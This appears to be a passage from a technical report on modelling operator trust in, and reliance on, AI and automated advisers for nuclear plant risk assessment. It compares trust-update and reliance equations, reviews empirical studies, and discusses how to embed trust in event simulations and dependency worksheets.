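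*A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019) makes trust depend on speed as well as reliability, and calibrates the model on 33 people supervising a swarm of robots. Under such a model, people could lose trust in an adviser that is never wrong but takes ninety seconds over each diagnosis.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on advice from language models. It offers no update equation, but its results show what one would have to reproduce. Conversations with a language model persuaded people considerably more than hints that only named an answer, but a good track record did not make conversations significantly more persuasive relative to hints. A simple count of right and wrong answers might therefore describe how history changes reliance on a language model, if the analyst sets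 a higher starting level of reliance for an adviser that can argue for its answers.

That starting level of trust would not carry over from human advisers to a language model. In the last experiment, people followed the language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, and a good record helped the model more than it helped the human.

### When the operator never learns the result

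If a simulation's trust update rule directly uses whether the advice was right, the virtual operator has information that a real one may lack. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model needs each result immediately, and they leave delayed results to further research.

In a study by Jones and colleagues, each participant discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that was either right on all of the first four or wrong on all of them. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the model's earlier mistakes had no detectable effect.

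Even feedback did not always stop people from relying on an unreliable model. In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answers and then discussed a question on which they had little confidence. The language model had been wrong all four times, but it still persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer.

The update rule should therefore use what the operator believes about the result. In the leak, the operator follows the third recommendation and cuts back the injection. If the falling water level has exposed the mistake before the fourth recommendation arrives, trust is 0.58 in both of the models compared above. If the operator doesn't yet know how the advice turned out, trust stays at 0.70 or 0.71. If the misleading instrument convinces the operator that the advice was right, trust rises to 0.73 or 0.74. The operator's belief changes trust by about 0.15, compared with about 0.01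 for the choice of equation.

Failures discovered late are easy to add to a Beta model, because the programmer can count them whenever the operator finds out. The juice-plant equation is less flexible because it assigns each fault to a particular trial, so the programmer has to decide whether a mistake discovered ten minutes late counts as an old fault or a new one.

Some rules avoid the problem by using the person's behaviour instead of the adviser's accuracy. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for adjusting trust while a system runs, estimates trust from the advice that the user accepts and rejects. A questionnaire sets the starting level and how uncertain the estimate is. Acceptances and rejections then enter a Beta distribution with

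*α* = *r* + *aW* and *β* = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*,

where *r* and *s* are the evidence from accepted and rejected advice, *a* is the level of trust assumed before any evidence, and *W* is the weight of that assumption. If *a* is 0.55 and *W* is 2, three acceptances and one rejection give an estimate of 4.1 / 6 = 0.68. The questionnaire has an odd feature: it does not reverse the scores for privacy concern and risk aversion, so a worried user starts with more trust.

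*Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025) also updates trust based on acceptance, for drivers who receive route advice. The learning rate depends on how much the driver regrets the journey, and trust does not change without regret.

In a control room, accepting automated advice is poor evidence of trusting it. If a model raised trust after each accepted recommendation, an operator who followed the adviser only because there was no alternative would appear to trust it more each time. A simulation that also used trust to predict acceptance would be circular.

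A rule that counts every case of agreement with the adviser as acceptance would also credit the adviser with decisions people had already made. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, 78.6% of beliefs did not change. The AI's recommendations tended to agree with what people already believed, which would partly explain why so few changed.

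### People who follow different patterns

Guo and Yang noticed that their equation followed some participants' trust closely and failed for others. They sorted the 39 participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust steadily, "oscillators" had trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" had low trust throughout.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people. Their participants steered a moving target on one screen while an automated detector, right 62% to 70% of the time, told them whether drone photographs on another screen showed a threat. After each of 100 ten-second trials, they saw whether the detector had been right and rated their trust. Chung and Yang report average Beta parameters for each type, from which the following values can be calculated:

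| Type | People | Starting trust | Change after one success | Change after one failure | Long-run trust at 66% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision maker | 91 | 0.64 | +0.002 | −0.003 | 0.70 |
| Disbeliever | 25 | 0.18 | +0.001 | −0.003 | 0.11 |
| Oscillator | 14 | 0.52 | +0.003 | −0.005 | 0.53 |

With the parameters of a typical Bayesian decision maker, trust would rise from 0.644 to 0.648 after two correct recommendations and fall to 0.645 after a wrong one. These changes are so small that a worksheet with one fixed trust rating would describe such an operator just as well. However, a wrong recommendation about a photograph has minor consequences, and one that threatens a reactor core might lower trust far more.

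Oscillators' reported trust swung widely, but the parameters in their row imply little response to success or failure because the model treats the swings as random scatter around a nearly constant level. Chung and Yang sorted people by average trust and by how badly the Beta model predicted their ratings, so "oscillator" largely means someone the model fits poorly. Such people may be reacting to something the model leaves out.

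The disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. Their checking took time away from steering, where they scored 562 points out of 1,000, compared with 695 for the Bayesian decision makers. In a control room, such checking would delay action.

A plant may be able to predict an operator's type in advance from personal characteristics. Chung and Yang measured 28 of these and found that seven differed between the types. Disbelievers were more neurotic and expected less of automation, while oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect and belief in traditional gender roles. A decision tree using these seven traits predicted people's types with 70% accuracy.

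The tree's 70% accuracy is no better than guessing that everyone was a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 participants were. The tree did find 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators in the test group, whom that guess would miss. But to do so and still reach only 70% overall, it must have mislabelled many Bayesian decision makers. The test group held about a fifth of the participants, so it probably contained only a few oscillators. Chung and Yang had also chosen the seven traits using data from all participants, including the test group, and with 28 characteristics, one or two differences would be likely to appear by chance. The tree might help to pick out people for a closer look, but it is not accurate enough to set an individual operator's parameters.

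The types may depend on the method. Chung and Yang cite other research that found two groups instead of three, such as "confident" and "skeptical" users of automated vehicles. In a control room, colleagues may also influence one another's trust. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulate how trust in automation spreads between team members and examine whether it converges or diverges.

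A model of the average operator can fail to match any real operator. The average parameters for all 130 participants give a long-run trust of 0.55 at 66% reliability, compared with 0.70 for the Bayesian decision makers and 0.11 for the disbelievers.

Averaging also hides a link between one error and the next. Suppose 80% of operators follow wrong advice with a probability of 0.8 and the rest with a probability of 0.1, and that nobody's trust changes. Overall, operators follow wrong advice 66% of the time. Using that average for two wrong recommendations in a row, an analyst would expect operators to follow both 44% of the time. The true figure is 51%, because most operators who follow the first recommendation are the trusting ones, so 78% of those who follow the first also follow the second.

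In simulator records, this pattern would look just like trust that grows with use. A trust-update equation fitted to the pooled records could reproduce the pattern and still be wrong about every individual operator. To avoid this, a modeller can give each simulated operator their own starting trust and learning weights, drawn from the spread found in real people, and then check whether explaining the data still requires trust to change during the event.

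## From trust to reliance on advice

An update rule produces a level of trust, but a PRA needs the probability that the operator will follow the next recommendation. A simulation therefore needs a second rule that turns trust into reliance. Researchers have proposed several such rules, which differ in when a loss of trust changes what the operator does.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray followed their early juice-plant study with a 1994 paper, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Operators could run the simulated plant automatically or by hand, and they tended to choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own skill. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, restate the equation, which in simpler symbols is

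*A*<sub>t</sub> = *f* × *A*<sub>t−1</sub> + *g* × (*T*<sub>t</sub> − *S*<sub>t</sub>) + *h* × *bias* + noise

*A* is the percentage of automatic control in a trial, *T* is trust and *S* is self-confidence. The bias is the operator's leaning toward or against manual control, and *f* sets how much past use carries over.

In an invented example, *f* is 0.5, *g* is 8 and the bias term adds 20. An operator with a trust of 8 out of 10 and a self-confidence of 5 settles at 88% automatic control. If trust drops to 4, half of the eventual drop in automatic control happens on the next trial, when it falls to 56%. It then falls to 40% and 32%, and approaches 24%.

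Lee's dissertation, which contains the experiments behind the 1994 paper, reports that this kind of model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Another experiment confirmed the result under different faults. But the model also uses past behaviour and a bias for each operator, so these percentages don't show how much trust explains by itself. For example, if an operator has left a controller on automatic for ten trials, it is easy to predict what they will do next without knowing how much they trust it.

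Operators also switched to manual control more readily than to automatic control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances disrupted manual control, very few switched to automatic, and the others stayed in manual even when it led to a catastrophic failure. Trust minus self-confidence can explain this only if operators kept their self-confidence despite the failure or had a strong bias towards manual control.

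### A preference with a threshold

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, explain in more detail why people keep to a choice. In decision field theory, a person's attention moves between possible outcomes, and each moment of attention pushes a running preference towards one option. The person decides when the preference reaches a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision, but an operator makes many, and each affects what the operator sees next.

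Gao and Lee therefore start with the operator's belief about how capable the automation is. If the operator can observe its performance, belief moves towards the true capability *C*:

*B*<sub>n</sub> = *B*<sub>n−1</sub> + (*C*<sub>n−1</sub> − *B*<sub>n−1</sub>) / *b*<sub>1</sub>

A value of 1 for *b*<sub>1</sub> means that the interface shows the capability perfectly, and larger values mean a less informative interface. If the operator cannot observe the automation, belief drifts back towards its initial value:

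*B*<sub>n</sub> = *B*<sub>n−1</sub> + (*B*<sub>0</sub> − *B*<sub>n−1</sub>) / *b*<sub>0</sub>

Trust follows belief with a delay, and preference is the difference between trust and self-confidence:

*T*<sub>n</sub> = (1 − *s*) × *T*<sub>n−1</sub> + *s* × *B*<sub>n</sub> + noise

*P*<sub>n</sub> = *T*<sub>n</sub> − *S*<sub>n</sub>

Self-confidence is modeled by equations of the same form, based on the operator's skill at manual control. An operator using automatic control switches to manual when *P* falls below −*θ*, and switches back when it rises above *θ*. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode.

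The following example uses Gao and Lee's values of *s* = 0.5, *θ* = 0.27, *b*<sub>1</sub> = 2 and a starting preference of 0.30, with no noise. The capability values are invented. Self-confidence stays at 0.60, and a fault cuts the automation's capability from 0.90 to 0.10 just before the first step.

| Step | Belief | Trust | Preference | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
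| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.35 | Manual |

At step 2 the operator already trusts the automation less than their own skill, but they take over only at step 4.

Suppose a technician then repairs the automation completely. If the operator can watch it perform while controlling the plant by hand, preference becomes positive after three more steps but passes 0.27 only after seven. If the operator can't watch it, belief moves only 2% of the remaining way back to 0.90 at each step (with Gao and Lee's *b*<sub>0</sub> of 50), and the operator takes about 160 steps to switch back.

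Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why people went back to repaired automation quickly in some experiments but not in others. An air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working without accepting what it shows, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. An AI adviser falls between the two because the operator can read every recommendation but, after rejecting the fourth one in the leak, may never learn whether opening the second cooling path would have worked.

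To test the model, Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators and compared them with 24 people who had run a juice plant with changing faults. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in automation use across four conditions. Gao and Lee chose some of the parameters by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures don't show how well the model would predict new data.

They also varied the parameters one at a time in the condition where the full model reached 79%. Removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%. Removing the delay between belief and trust still gave 77%, and making the automation's capability perfectly visible gave 80%. The data therefore strongly support the threshold but provide little evidence on whether trust itself changes slowly. People in the experiment usually spent a whole four-minute trial in either automatic or manual control, which a model without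 a threshold cannot reproduce.

Across many simulated operators, the use of automation follows an S-shaped curve. Gao and Lee's fitted curve is

Use = 100 / (1 + *e*<sup>−5.13(*P* + 0.09)</sup>).

In the leak, one mistake lowered trust from 0.70 to 0.58 in the experience model described earlier. If the same scale applies, an operator with a self-confidence of 0.60 would follow a recommendation 73% of the time before the mistake and 59% after. With a self-confidence of 0.20, the figures would be 95% and 92%. The same loss of trust reduces reliance much more for an operator who was nearly undecided.

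The threshold model predicts a different result for an individual operator. With a self-confidence of 0.60, preference falls only from 0.10 to −0.02, well above −0.27, so an operator who had been following the adviser would continue. This persistence is plausible for a pump that stays on automatic until someone intervenes, but each recommendation calls for a new decision, so the habit may be weaker with advice.

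### Trust and self-confidence as hidden states

In 2023, Williams and colleagues modeled trust without assuming that self-confidence simply cancels it. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a system moves at random between states that an observer has to infer from indirect evidence. They left out the usual reward function because they wanted to describe people rather than choose actions for a machine.

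The hidden states are the four combinations of low or high trust and low or high self-confidence. Changes in the person's performance and the help the automation gives affect how the person moves between these states. The observer sees whether the person relies on the automation and how confident the person claims to be. After each observation, the model updates the probability of each state.

Williams and colleagues fitted the model to an online game in which 340 people steered a penguin past six obstacles in each of ten trials. Before each trial, players chose whether to switch on an assistant, which in fact only multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5. The factor changed after the fifth trial. The assistant could therefore help a player who overreacted and hinder one who was already steering well. The fitted model gives these probabilities of switching it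 on:

| Trust | Self-confidence | Probability of reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 51% |
| Low | High | 10% |
| High | Low | 50% |
| High | High | 89% |

Under the 1994 rule, people with high trust and low self-confidence should rely on the assistant most. Here they rely on it only half the time. Trust strongly affects reliance when self-confidence is high but has almost no effect when it is low.

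This partly agrees with the S-shaped curve, since in both models a loss of trust has little effect on an unconfident operator. But in Gao and Lee's curve that operator follows nearly every recommendation, while in the penguin game the share is closer to half. In a PRA, the probability of following wrong advice would be 92% with the first model and 50% with the second.

Williams and colleagues chose which states to call "high trust" after fitting the model, using the known association between trust and reliance. The jump from 10% to 89% therefore comes partly from the labelling and is not independent evidence for that association. The players' own ratings provide a partial check. The model distinguished high from low stated trust with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

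The hidden-state model predicted reliance with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for stated trust minus stated self-confidence. The model had an advantage in this comparison because it has 152 parameters and used the players' past choices, while the other predictor used only two ratings. Williams and colleagues could not tell which feature of the model produced the improvement.

The model's account of how trust changes is less certain. The 340 players completed ten trials each, which gives an average of about 43 transitions for each of the 72 combinations of state and event. Some estimates are hard to believe out of context. For example, players with low trust and low self-confidence had at least a 98% chance of moving to high trust after their collisions and time both got worse. Williams and colleagues suggest that these players blamed themselves rather than the assistant. Similarly, an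 operator who blames their own reading of the instruments for the third mistake in the leak might keep trusting the adviser.

### When stated trust and reliance come apart

People who report more trust in automation rely on it only slightly more on average, which is less than might be expected if trust strongly controlled reliance. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between questionnaire ratings of trust and use of automation or agreement with it. The weighted average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation between people. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from only six participants. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also concluded that the average correlation across people was quite low.

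These results compare different people, whereas a simulation has to model what happens when one person's trust changes. Suppose one operator's trust falls from 8 to 5 and their reliance from 80% to 50%, while another's trust falls from 5 to 2 and their reliance from 90% to 60%. Both lose 3 points of trust and 30 percentage points of reliance, but the more trusting operator relies less on the advice both before and after the change. Trust can therefore correlate weakly with reliance across people and still strongly affect each person's reliance. But when the correlation is weak, an analyst can't give two operators different probabilities of following advice just because their trust ratings differ.

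Pooling groups can also create a correlation that does not exist within any of them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants. Within the groups that saw different kinds of explanation, the correlations were negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. Differences between the groups probably produced the positive overall correlation. An analyst who took 0.425 as the effect of trust could get even its direction wrong for a particular kind of explanation.

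People may also rely on an AI they openly distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had low trust in AI because of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. They had high trust in human experts but relied on them less, partly because of social barriers to asking them. The interviews offer reasons for this pattern but do not measure the size of the effect.

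The first experiment by Jones and colleagues showed a similar gap. Participants rated a consistently wrong language model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet it still persuaded most of them. They also had little confidence in their own answers to the final question. In the third experiment, participants who saw the correct answers were confident about the final question, and a model with an equally bad record was only about a third as persuasive. The participants and other details differed, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it fits the idea that self-confidence matters as well as trust.

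The strongest evidence that trust does matter comes from studies that measure it before each decision. In *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed a series of 30 cases with AI advice and rated their trust after each one. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. However, the figures pool many doctors, and those who often reported high trust may have differed from the others in knowledge or care.

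Taking the rating first also avoids a problem in the penguin game, where players rated their trust after choosing whether to use the assistant. In a regression on those ratings, switching the assistant on was associated with 28.7 more points of trust out of 100. Players might have trusted the assistant because they had just used it, rather than used it because they trusted it. They had read a definition of trust as "assured reliance", which would encourage them to give similar answers about trust and reliance.

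Patton looked more directly at changes in trust. In an experiment where participants identified hostile ships, changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence affected how much they used the automation. This is better support for simulating trust than the correlations between people are, but it also means that a simulation has to track self-confidence. IDAC's self-confidence factor would be too broad for this.

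### Workload, risk, rules and the effort of checking

In the same experiment, perceived workload also affected use. Patton's review found that people usually depend on automation more as tasks get harder, though some studies found the opposite. In one of those studies, people under a higher workload trusted the automation less but also looked at the automated task less often. During the leak, a flood of alarms could make the operator more likely to accept the third recommendation without checking it, even as their trust falls.

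Perceived risk has less consistent effects. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (Yamani, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 papers to identify what influences trust in AI at nuclear plants, six of which dealt with risk. In some studies, higher risk made people rely on automation more than on human teammates. In others, it reduced their use of automation, or made them more accurate because they spent longer checking. Yamani and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied how the risks specific to nuclear operation affect trust in language models. An analyst therefore has no good basis for deciding whether danger to the reactor core should raise or lower the probability that the operator follows the adviser.

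Plant rules can override the effect of trust on reliance. If a procedure requires operators to follow the adviser unless a supervisor objects, they may follow nearly every recommendation regardless of how much they trust the adviser. Patton cites a theory by Hoff and Bashir that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide, and when they can't tell how much the automation is helping. A model could therefore need a different link between trust and reliance for the same operator at another plant.

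Trust also affects whether operators check the advice. Lee's operators monitored untrusted automation more often. In the studies that Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less (average correlation of −0.31). In *Show me the evidence*, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (−0.29), and one participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

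A simulation should model how often operators check advice separately from how willing they are to accept it. Suppose an operator with high trust checks the second water-level instrument 20% of the time, an operator with low trust checks it 70% of the time, and a check exposes a wrong recommendation four times out of five. If both follow every recommendation they haven't found to be wrong, the high-trust operator follows 84% of wrong recommendations and the low-trust operator follows 44%. The low-trust operator need not reject more good advice, because a check will usually confirm it, but will take longer over each decision. If low trust instead made the operator less willing to accept any advice, the operator would also reject more good advice.

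How long a check takes may also affect how often people do it. Patton treats one study separately because participants had to ask for extra information instead of glancing at a display. In that study, people with more trust asked for it more often (a correlation of 0.35). A rule for how trust affects checking on one interface may therefore not hold for another.

### Modelling reliance without trust

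Given these problems, an analyst could leave trust out and predict reliance directly from the adviser's record, the operator's workload and the type of recommendation. Raees and Papangelis argue for treating reliance as a behavioural construct separate from trust, because someone may highly trust a system that agrees with them even if they have not properly assessed its advice. Their argument is about measurement, but it also applies to modelling, because control-room logs record reliance, not trust.

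Gao and Lee describe neural networks that learn to predict people's decisions from inputs and outputs, without representing the mental process between them. A simpler model could be a regression on the adviser's last few results and the current workload. It would need no trust questionnaire or assumption about how trust leads to action.

Jones and colleagues' experiments show that a direct model could work. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a reliable or unreliable language model, so the gap in persuasion that appeared with feedback must come from the language model's record. A direct model can include this effect without specifying whether trust, doubt about the language model's competence or a simple rule such as "do the opposite" produced it. However, Patton cites several studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of the link between automation's reliability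 and people's use of it.

The best reason to keep a hidden trust variable is that it may help predict behaviour in situations nobody has observed. Suppose four things affect an operator's trust in the adviser: its accuracy, its speed, its explanations and what colleagues say about it. Each may affect whether the operator follows the advice, checks it or takes over manually. A direct model that estimates every pairing separately needs 4 × 3 = 12 estimates. If all the effects pass through trust, 4 + 3 = 7 are enough. An analyst who knew how a slow adviser affects trust, and how trust affects checking, could then predict how a slow adviser affects checking, even if no experiment had tested that combination.

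Gao and Lee's explanation of recovery after a repair is a modest example. They changed only whether operators could see the automation's performance, and got quick recovery when operators could see it and slow recovery when they could not. A regression fitted only to automation that people could always observe would have no basis for predicting the slow recovery. But Gao and Lee already knew the experimental results they were explaining, and they call for tests on a wider range of data. Williams and colleagues likewise leave to future work the question of how well their probabilities transfer to other settings.

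Some influences on reliance can bypass trust. Workload can change reliance while trust stays the same, and a plant rule can fix reliance at nearly 100%. Each such influence needs its own direct link to behaviour, so if there are many, including a trust variable saves few or no links in the model.

The hidden variable also need not match what operators report on a questionnaire. Williams and colleagues estimated trust without using the players' trust ratings. A state inferred from choices could still be useful if it predicted how often people check advice or how soon they take over, and the weak correlations with stated trust would then matter less. However, an analyst could not set the starting level by asking operators how much they trust a new adviser, and would have to watch them use it first. *Adjust for Trust* found that methods based only on features of the interaction could not accurately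 identify moments of high and low stated trust, so what a simulator study has to record depends on whether the model uses inferred or stated trust.

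## Adding trust to an event simulation

To include trust, an event simulation needs one rule that updates the operator's trust after each experience and another that converts that trust into a probability of following the next recommendation. HUNTER or ADS-IDAC could supply the rest of the simulation, since both already simulate an operator and a plant together. The loop described below combines these parts, and neither program contains it.

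### One pass through the loop

The analyst first sets the condition of the plant and the operator's starting trust. The program then repeats these steps:

1. **Advice arrives.** The adviser reads the displayed plant values, which may be false, and makes a recommendation. The program compares the recommendation with the true state of the plant and records whether it is right.
2. **The operator follows or rejects it.** The program calculates the chance of following from trust and draws the choice at random. A fuller model would also use self-confidence and workload. An operator who rejects the advice needs another action, which may also be wrong.
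3. **The plant responds.** The plant model advances by the time that the decision and the action took.
4. **The operator may learn whether the advice was right.** The operator judges this from the displayed values, so the verdict may be "right", "wrong" or "not yet known", and it may be mistaken.
5. **Trust changes.** The program updates trust from the operator's verdict. If there is no verdict, trust stays the same, and the program keeps the recommendation on a list in case evidence arrives later.
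6. **The cycle repeats** with the next recommendation, until the plant is safe or has failed.

The program needs both the record from step 1 and the verdict from step 4. It uses the record to count errors and the verdict to update trust. The loop makes the operator's next action in HUNTER's equations depend on trust as well, and gives trust its own equation:

*T*<sub>n+1</sub> = *U*(*T*<sub>n</sub>, *v*<sub>n</sub>)

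Here *T*<sub>n</sub> is trust before recommendation *n*, *v*<sub>n</sub> is the verdict on that recommendation, and *U* is whichever update rule the analyst has chosen.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a similar loop to choose a robot's actions, whereas a safety analyst would use it to estimate how often a person makes a mistake. The robot clears a table while a person watches and can step in. It treats the person's trust as a hidden state that affects whether they intervene. It removes three plastic bottles first to build trust, and only then tries the wine glass. A robot that ignored trust would start with the glass, which earns the highest reward, and people with little initial trust would stop it unnecessarily. The study tested the model with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot.

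### Three recommendations, one of them wrong

An invented example shows what the loop adds. It leaves out the plant and uses a Beta trust model, in which trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). At the start, *a* is 8 and *b* is 2, so trust is 0.8. The probability that the operator follows the next recommendation equals trust. After every step, the operator learns whether the advice was right. Right advice adds 1 to *a*, and wrong advice adds 4 to *b*.

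The adviser makes three recommendations, and one is wrong. A wrong response means following the wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one. If the wrong recommendation comes first, the operator follows it with probability 0.8. Trust then falls to 8/14, or 0.571, so the operator rejects the second recommendation with probability 0.429. That recommendation turns out to be right, so trust rises to 9/15, or 0.6, and the operator rejects the third with probability 0.4. The expected number of wrong responses is the sum of these three probabilities.

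| Position of the wrong advice | Error at 1 | Error at 2 | Error at 3 | Expected wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.800 | 0.429 | 0.400 | 1.63 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.818 | 0.400 | 1.42 |
| Third | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.833 | 1.22 |

If trust stays at 0.8, the expected number is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.20, regardless of when the wrong recommendation comes. Using a fixed trust rating gives nearly the right number when the wrong recommendation comes last, but a number about a quarter too low when it comes first.

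Almost all of the difference comes from rejecting good advice. The operator follows the wrong recommendation with probability 0.80 if it comes first and 0.83 if it comes last, but rejects an expected 0.83 good recommendations in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Changes in trust raise the number of wrong responses by a third in this example, but they would hardly affect plant risk if rejecting good advice only delays the response by a minute.

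The size of the effect also depends on the invented weights and the operator's starting counts. If a wrong recommendation added 1 to *b* instead of 4, the expected number of wrong responses would be 1.32 with the mistake first and still 1.22 with it last. With the original weights, an experienced operator with starting counts of 80 and 20 would be expected to make 1.26 wrong responses with the mistake first and 1.20 with it last.

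### When a fixed rating gives the same answer

The simulation and the worksheet agree exactly if the operator gets no feedback during the event. Trust then stays at 0.8, and both methods give 1.20 in any order. This holds even if the operator learns of the mistake an hour later, as long as no decisions remain by then. The methods also agree if there is only one decision, because trust has no later choice to affect. Both cases require the analyst to rate the starting trust correctly and convert it into reliance by the same rule.

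Agreement on the total can be misleading. Suppose the wrong recommendation is equally likely to come first, second or third. The simulation then gives an average of 1.42 wrong responses. A fixed trust of 0.58 gives the same total, but for the wrong reasons:

| | Following the wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing trust, average of the three orders | 0.82 | 0.60 | 1.42 |
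| Fixed trust of 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 1.42 |

An analyst who adjusted the rating until the total matched simulator data would underestimate over-reliance by almost a third. A worksheet with a separate probability for each kind of error could match both averages, but it would still miss the effect of order.

### Average trust and joint failures

Trust may differ between runs because operators start with different levels or learn different things. If the chance of an error changes linearly with trust, the analyst needs only the average trust to calculate the chance of an error at one step.

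For example, suppose operators find out whether advice was right only by following it. If the first recommendation is wrong, the 80% of operators who follow it have their trust fall to 0.571, while the other 20% still have a trust of 0.8. Average trust is then 0.617, so the chance of rejecting the next recommendation, which is right, should be 0.383. Calculating the two groups separately gives the same answer: 0.8 × 0.429 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.383.

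This shortcut fails when the line is curved. On Gao and Lee's S-shaped curve, with a self-confidence of 0.20, operators with a trust of 0.9 follow 98% of recommendations and operators with a trust of 0.1 follow 49%. An equal mixture of the two follows 74%, but the curve gives 88% for their average trust of 0.5.

A PRA often needs the chance of two failures in the same event, and average trust is then not enough even with a straight line. The general formula is

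P(*F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub>) = P(*F*<sub>1</sub>) × P(*F*<sub>2</sub>) + Cov(*F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub>).

The covariance, Cov, measures how much more often the failures occur together than they would if they were independent. In the example, an operator follows the wrong first recommendation and then rejects the right second one with a probability of 0.8 × 0.429 = 0.343. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.383 = 0.306. The covariance is the difference, 0.037, which arises because the operators who made the first error are the ones who lost trust.

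PRA analysts already know this problem from equipment. If they estimate the failure rates of two pumps from the same data, an estimate that is too low for one pump is too low for the other. Multiplying the two average probabilities then understates the chance that both pumps fail. In its 2008 guidance, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) recommended that analysts draw one failure rate in each simulation run and use it for every pump that shares the data. In several PRAs that EPRI surveyed, this correction raised core damage frequency by less than 10%, though it could be significant for particular combinations, such as several valves rupturing together. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, also warns that software may discard a combination as too improbable before analysts apply the correction.

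For trust, the correction matters most when errors are rare. If operators follow wrong advice 80% of the time on average, the chance of following it twice is 64% if the two choices are independent, and it cannot exceed 80% even if they are not. The gap can be much larger for rare errors. If 10% of operators reject correct advice 31% of the time and the rest reject it 1% of the time, the average is 4%. Treating the choices as independent gives a 0.16% chance of two rejections in a row, but the true figure is 0.97%, six times as high. Giving each simulated operator their own starting trust captures this spread, much as EPRI's single failure rate does for pumps.

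### The worksheet analyst's reply

The three-recommendation example needs no simulation. The operator always learns the truth, so trust follows the same path in every run with the same order of recommendations. An analyst using a worksheet can draw an event tree with three branches, one for each position of the wrong recommendation, and write an updated trust rating at each decision. The tree needs only five ratings (0.8, 0.571, 0.818, 0.6 and 0.833) and reproduces every number in the first table. So the premise that a worksheet cannot represent changing trust is not true in general.

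The NRC already has a worksheet method that revises ratings after an earlier action. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) describes this method, IDHEAS-DEP, which is a companion to IDHEAS-ECA. The analyst works out how failure at one action changes the conditions for the next, whereas older methods apply a general level of dependence. The analyst first checks whether the two actions share a function or system, a time period, personnel, a location or a procedure. If they share none of these, the second action's HEP stays the same.

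For each link that matters, the analyst can look up an added failure probability, *P*<sub>d</sub>, in a table. The quick version of the method combines these values with the original HEP, *P*<sub>2</sub>:

Revised HEP = 1 − (1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>d1</sub>)(1 − *P*<sub>d2</sub>)…

In the leak, the third and fourth recommendations both concern core cooling. An operator who wrongly cut back the injection may misunderstand the plant's state, and part of the situation is now unfamiliar. Together, these contribute 0.1. If the operator has two to three times as long as the next action takes, time pressure contributes 0.01. With the earlier HEP of 0.042 and no other links, the resulting HEP is 1 − 0.958 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.146. In the detailed version, the analyst instead fills in IDHEAS-ECA again with the changed conditions.

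This is close to an updated trust rating, but the operator's failure triggers it, not the adviser's. An operator who rightly rejects the third recommendation has not failed, so the analyst does no dependence analysis, even though the operator now has good reason to distrust the adviser. The added probabilities can only raise the second HEP, so a run of good advice cannot lower the modelled probability that the operator rejects the next good recommendation. Kichline and colleagues also have analysts split longer chains of failures into pairs. The method dates from 2021 and may still change. In a notice titled *Research Information Letter Report* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission invited comments on it until 26 January 2026.

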